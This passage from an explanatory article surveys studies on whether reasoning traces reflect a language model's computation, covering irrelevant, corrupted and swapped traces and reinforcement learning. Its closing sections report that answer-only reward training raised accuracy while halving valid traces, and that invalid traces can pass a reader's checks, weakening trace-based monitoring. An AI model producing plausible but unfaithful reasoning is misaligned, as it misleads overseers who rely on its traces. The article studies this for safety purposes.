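| School problems, up to 15 operations, small model trained from scratch | 100.0% | 81.7% | 87.6% |
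| School problems, 20 operations, same models | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| Competition mathematics, pretrained Qwen2.5-32B | 66.3% | 44.5% | 49.5% |

Irrelevant traces did better than no traces only for the small maze models. In every other row, they did slightly worse than no traces, and correct traces were clearly best.

The task may explain the exception. Like the blank placeholders in Sarwar's experiment, an irrelevant trace gives the model extra positions in which to process the problem. But it can't carry intermediate results forward, so the whole calculation still has to fit within the model's layers. That may be enough to examine many parts of a maze at once, but it isn't enough for 20 calculations that each depend on the previous result. Puduppully and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that the unfamiliar mazes have different walls on a grid of the same size, while the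 harder school problems need longer chains.

The answers differ too. A path through a maze is a sequence of squares, so the model can keep working as it writes the answer, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number.

The number of operations in the test problems matters for the same reason. At four operations, swapped traces, clean traces and no traces all give perfect scores. Someone who stopped testing there would conclude that the content of a trace is irrelevant, while someone who tested only at 20 operations would conclude that it is essential.

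Pretraining helps explain why damaged numbers do so little harm to some models. Qwen2.5-32B could already do arithmetic, so it didn't have to learn it from the traces. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* that training on long traces mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows. They found that wrong-answer traces worked nearly as well as correct ones. They also trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B only on problems that each could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and both models still improved on other problems. Variety in the problems made little difference, since training on 500 problems with up to 128 solutions each worked about as well as training on 16,000 with up to four each.

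A weaker model has less pretrained ability to rely on. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions containing realistic errors, such as multiplying instead of dividing, that were usually carried through to the end. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy fell from 43.6% with intact solutions to an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupt. Pretraining may not fully explain the contrast with Qwen. Random digits cancel out over many examples, whereas solutions that consistently use the wrong operation teach a wrong method. Some of the corrupted solutions also ended in wrong answers.

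Reinforcement learning then brought these models back to about 60%, almost regardless of how corrupt their training solutions had been. A model with no fine-tuning beforehand reached only 35.0%. A model fine-tuned on just eight short examples with nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, scored 69.3% after reinforcement learning. The examples could have taught it little except the layout, which seems to have been enough for reinforcement learning to build on. But reinforcement learning also supplied thousands of real problems and rewarded correct answers, so the model's ability to solve them didn't come from the layout alone.

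### What an invalid trace leaves open

Puduppully and colleagues point out that a model may do useful computation even when its written trace is invalid. It may calculate the right value internally but write the wrong name beside it, or use a garbled line to store numbers for later steps. The model trained on 30% shuffled traces scored 75% at 15 operations, compared with 25% without traces, so its unreadable text clearly helped. They also note that they didn't measure whether a trace faithfully records the computation behind an answer.

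Training on swapped traces also forces a model to answer without a relevant trace. This shows what a transformer can do without one, but a model trained normally may rely heavily on what it writes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested this by replacing a model's trace with one of similar length from another problem. In every model tested, the swap lowered the average probability of the model's original answer. The words in the traces therefore affected the answer, though not necessarily in the way a human reader would assume.

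Training that rewards only the final answer provides the most worrying evidence for anyone who reads traces as explanations. Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This decline isn't inevitable, since the loop-free model's traces stayed almost entirely valid on familiar mazes.

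Valmeekam's group concludes that relying on traces for monitoring in safety-critical work is unwise, and recommends checking the solutions independently. Puduppully and colleagues accept that monitoring can be useful even when traces are imperfect, but warn against assuming that traces which are reliable on familiar problems will stay reliable on harder ones. On the hardest problems in their study, a reader who checked only the arithmetic and the definitions would have accepted about half of the invalid traces behind correct answers, because the mistakes were visible only when compared with the original problem.
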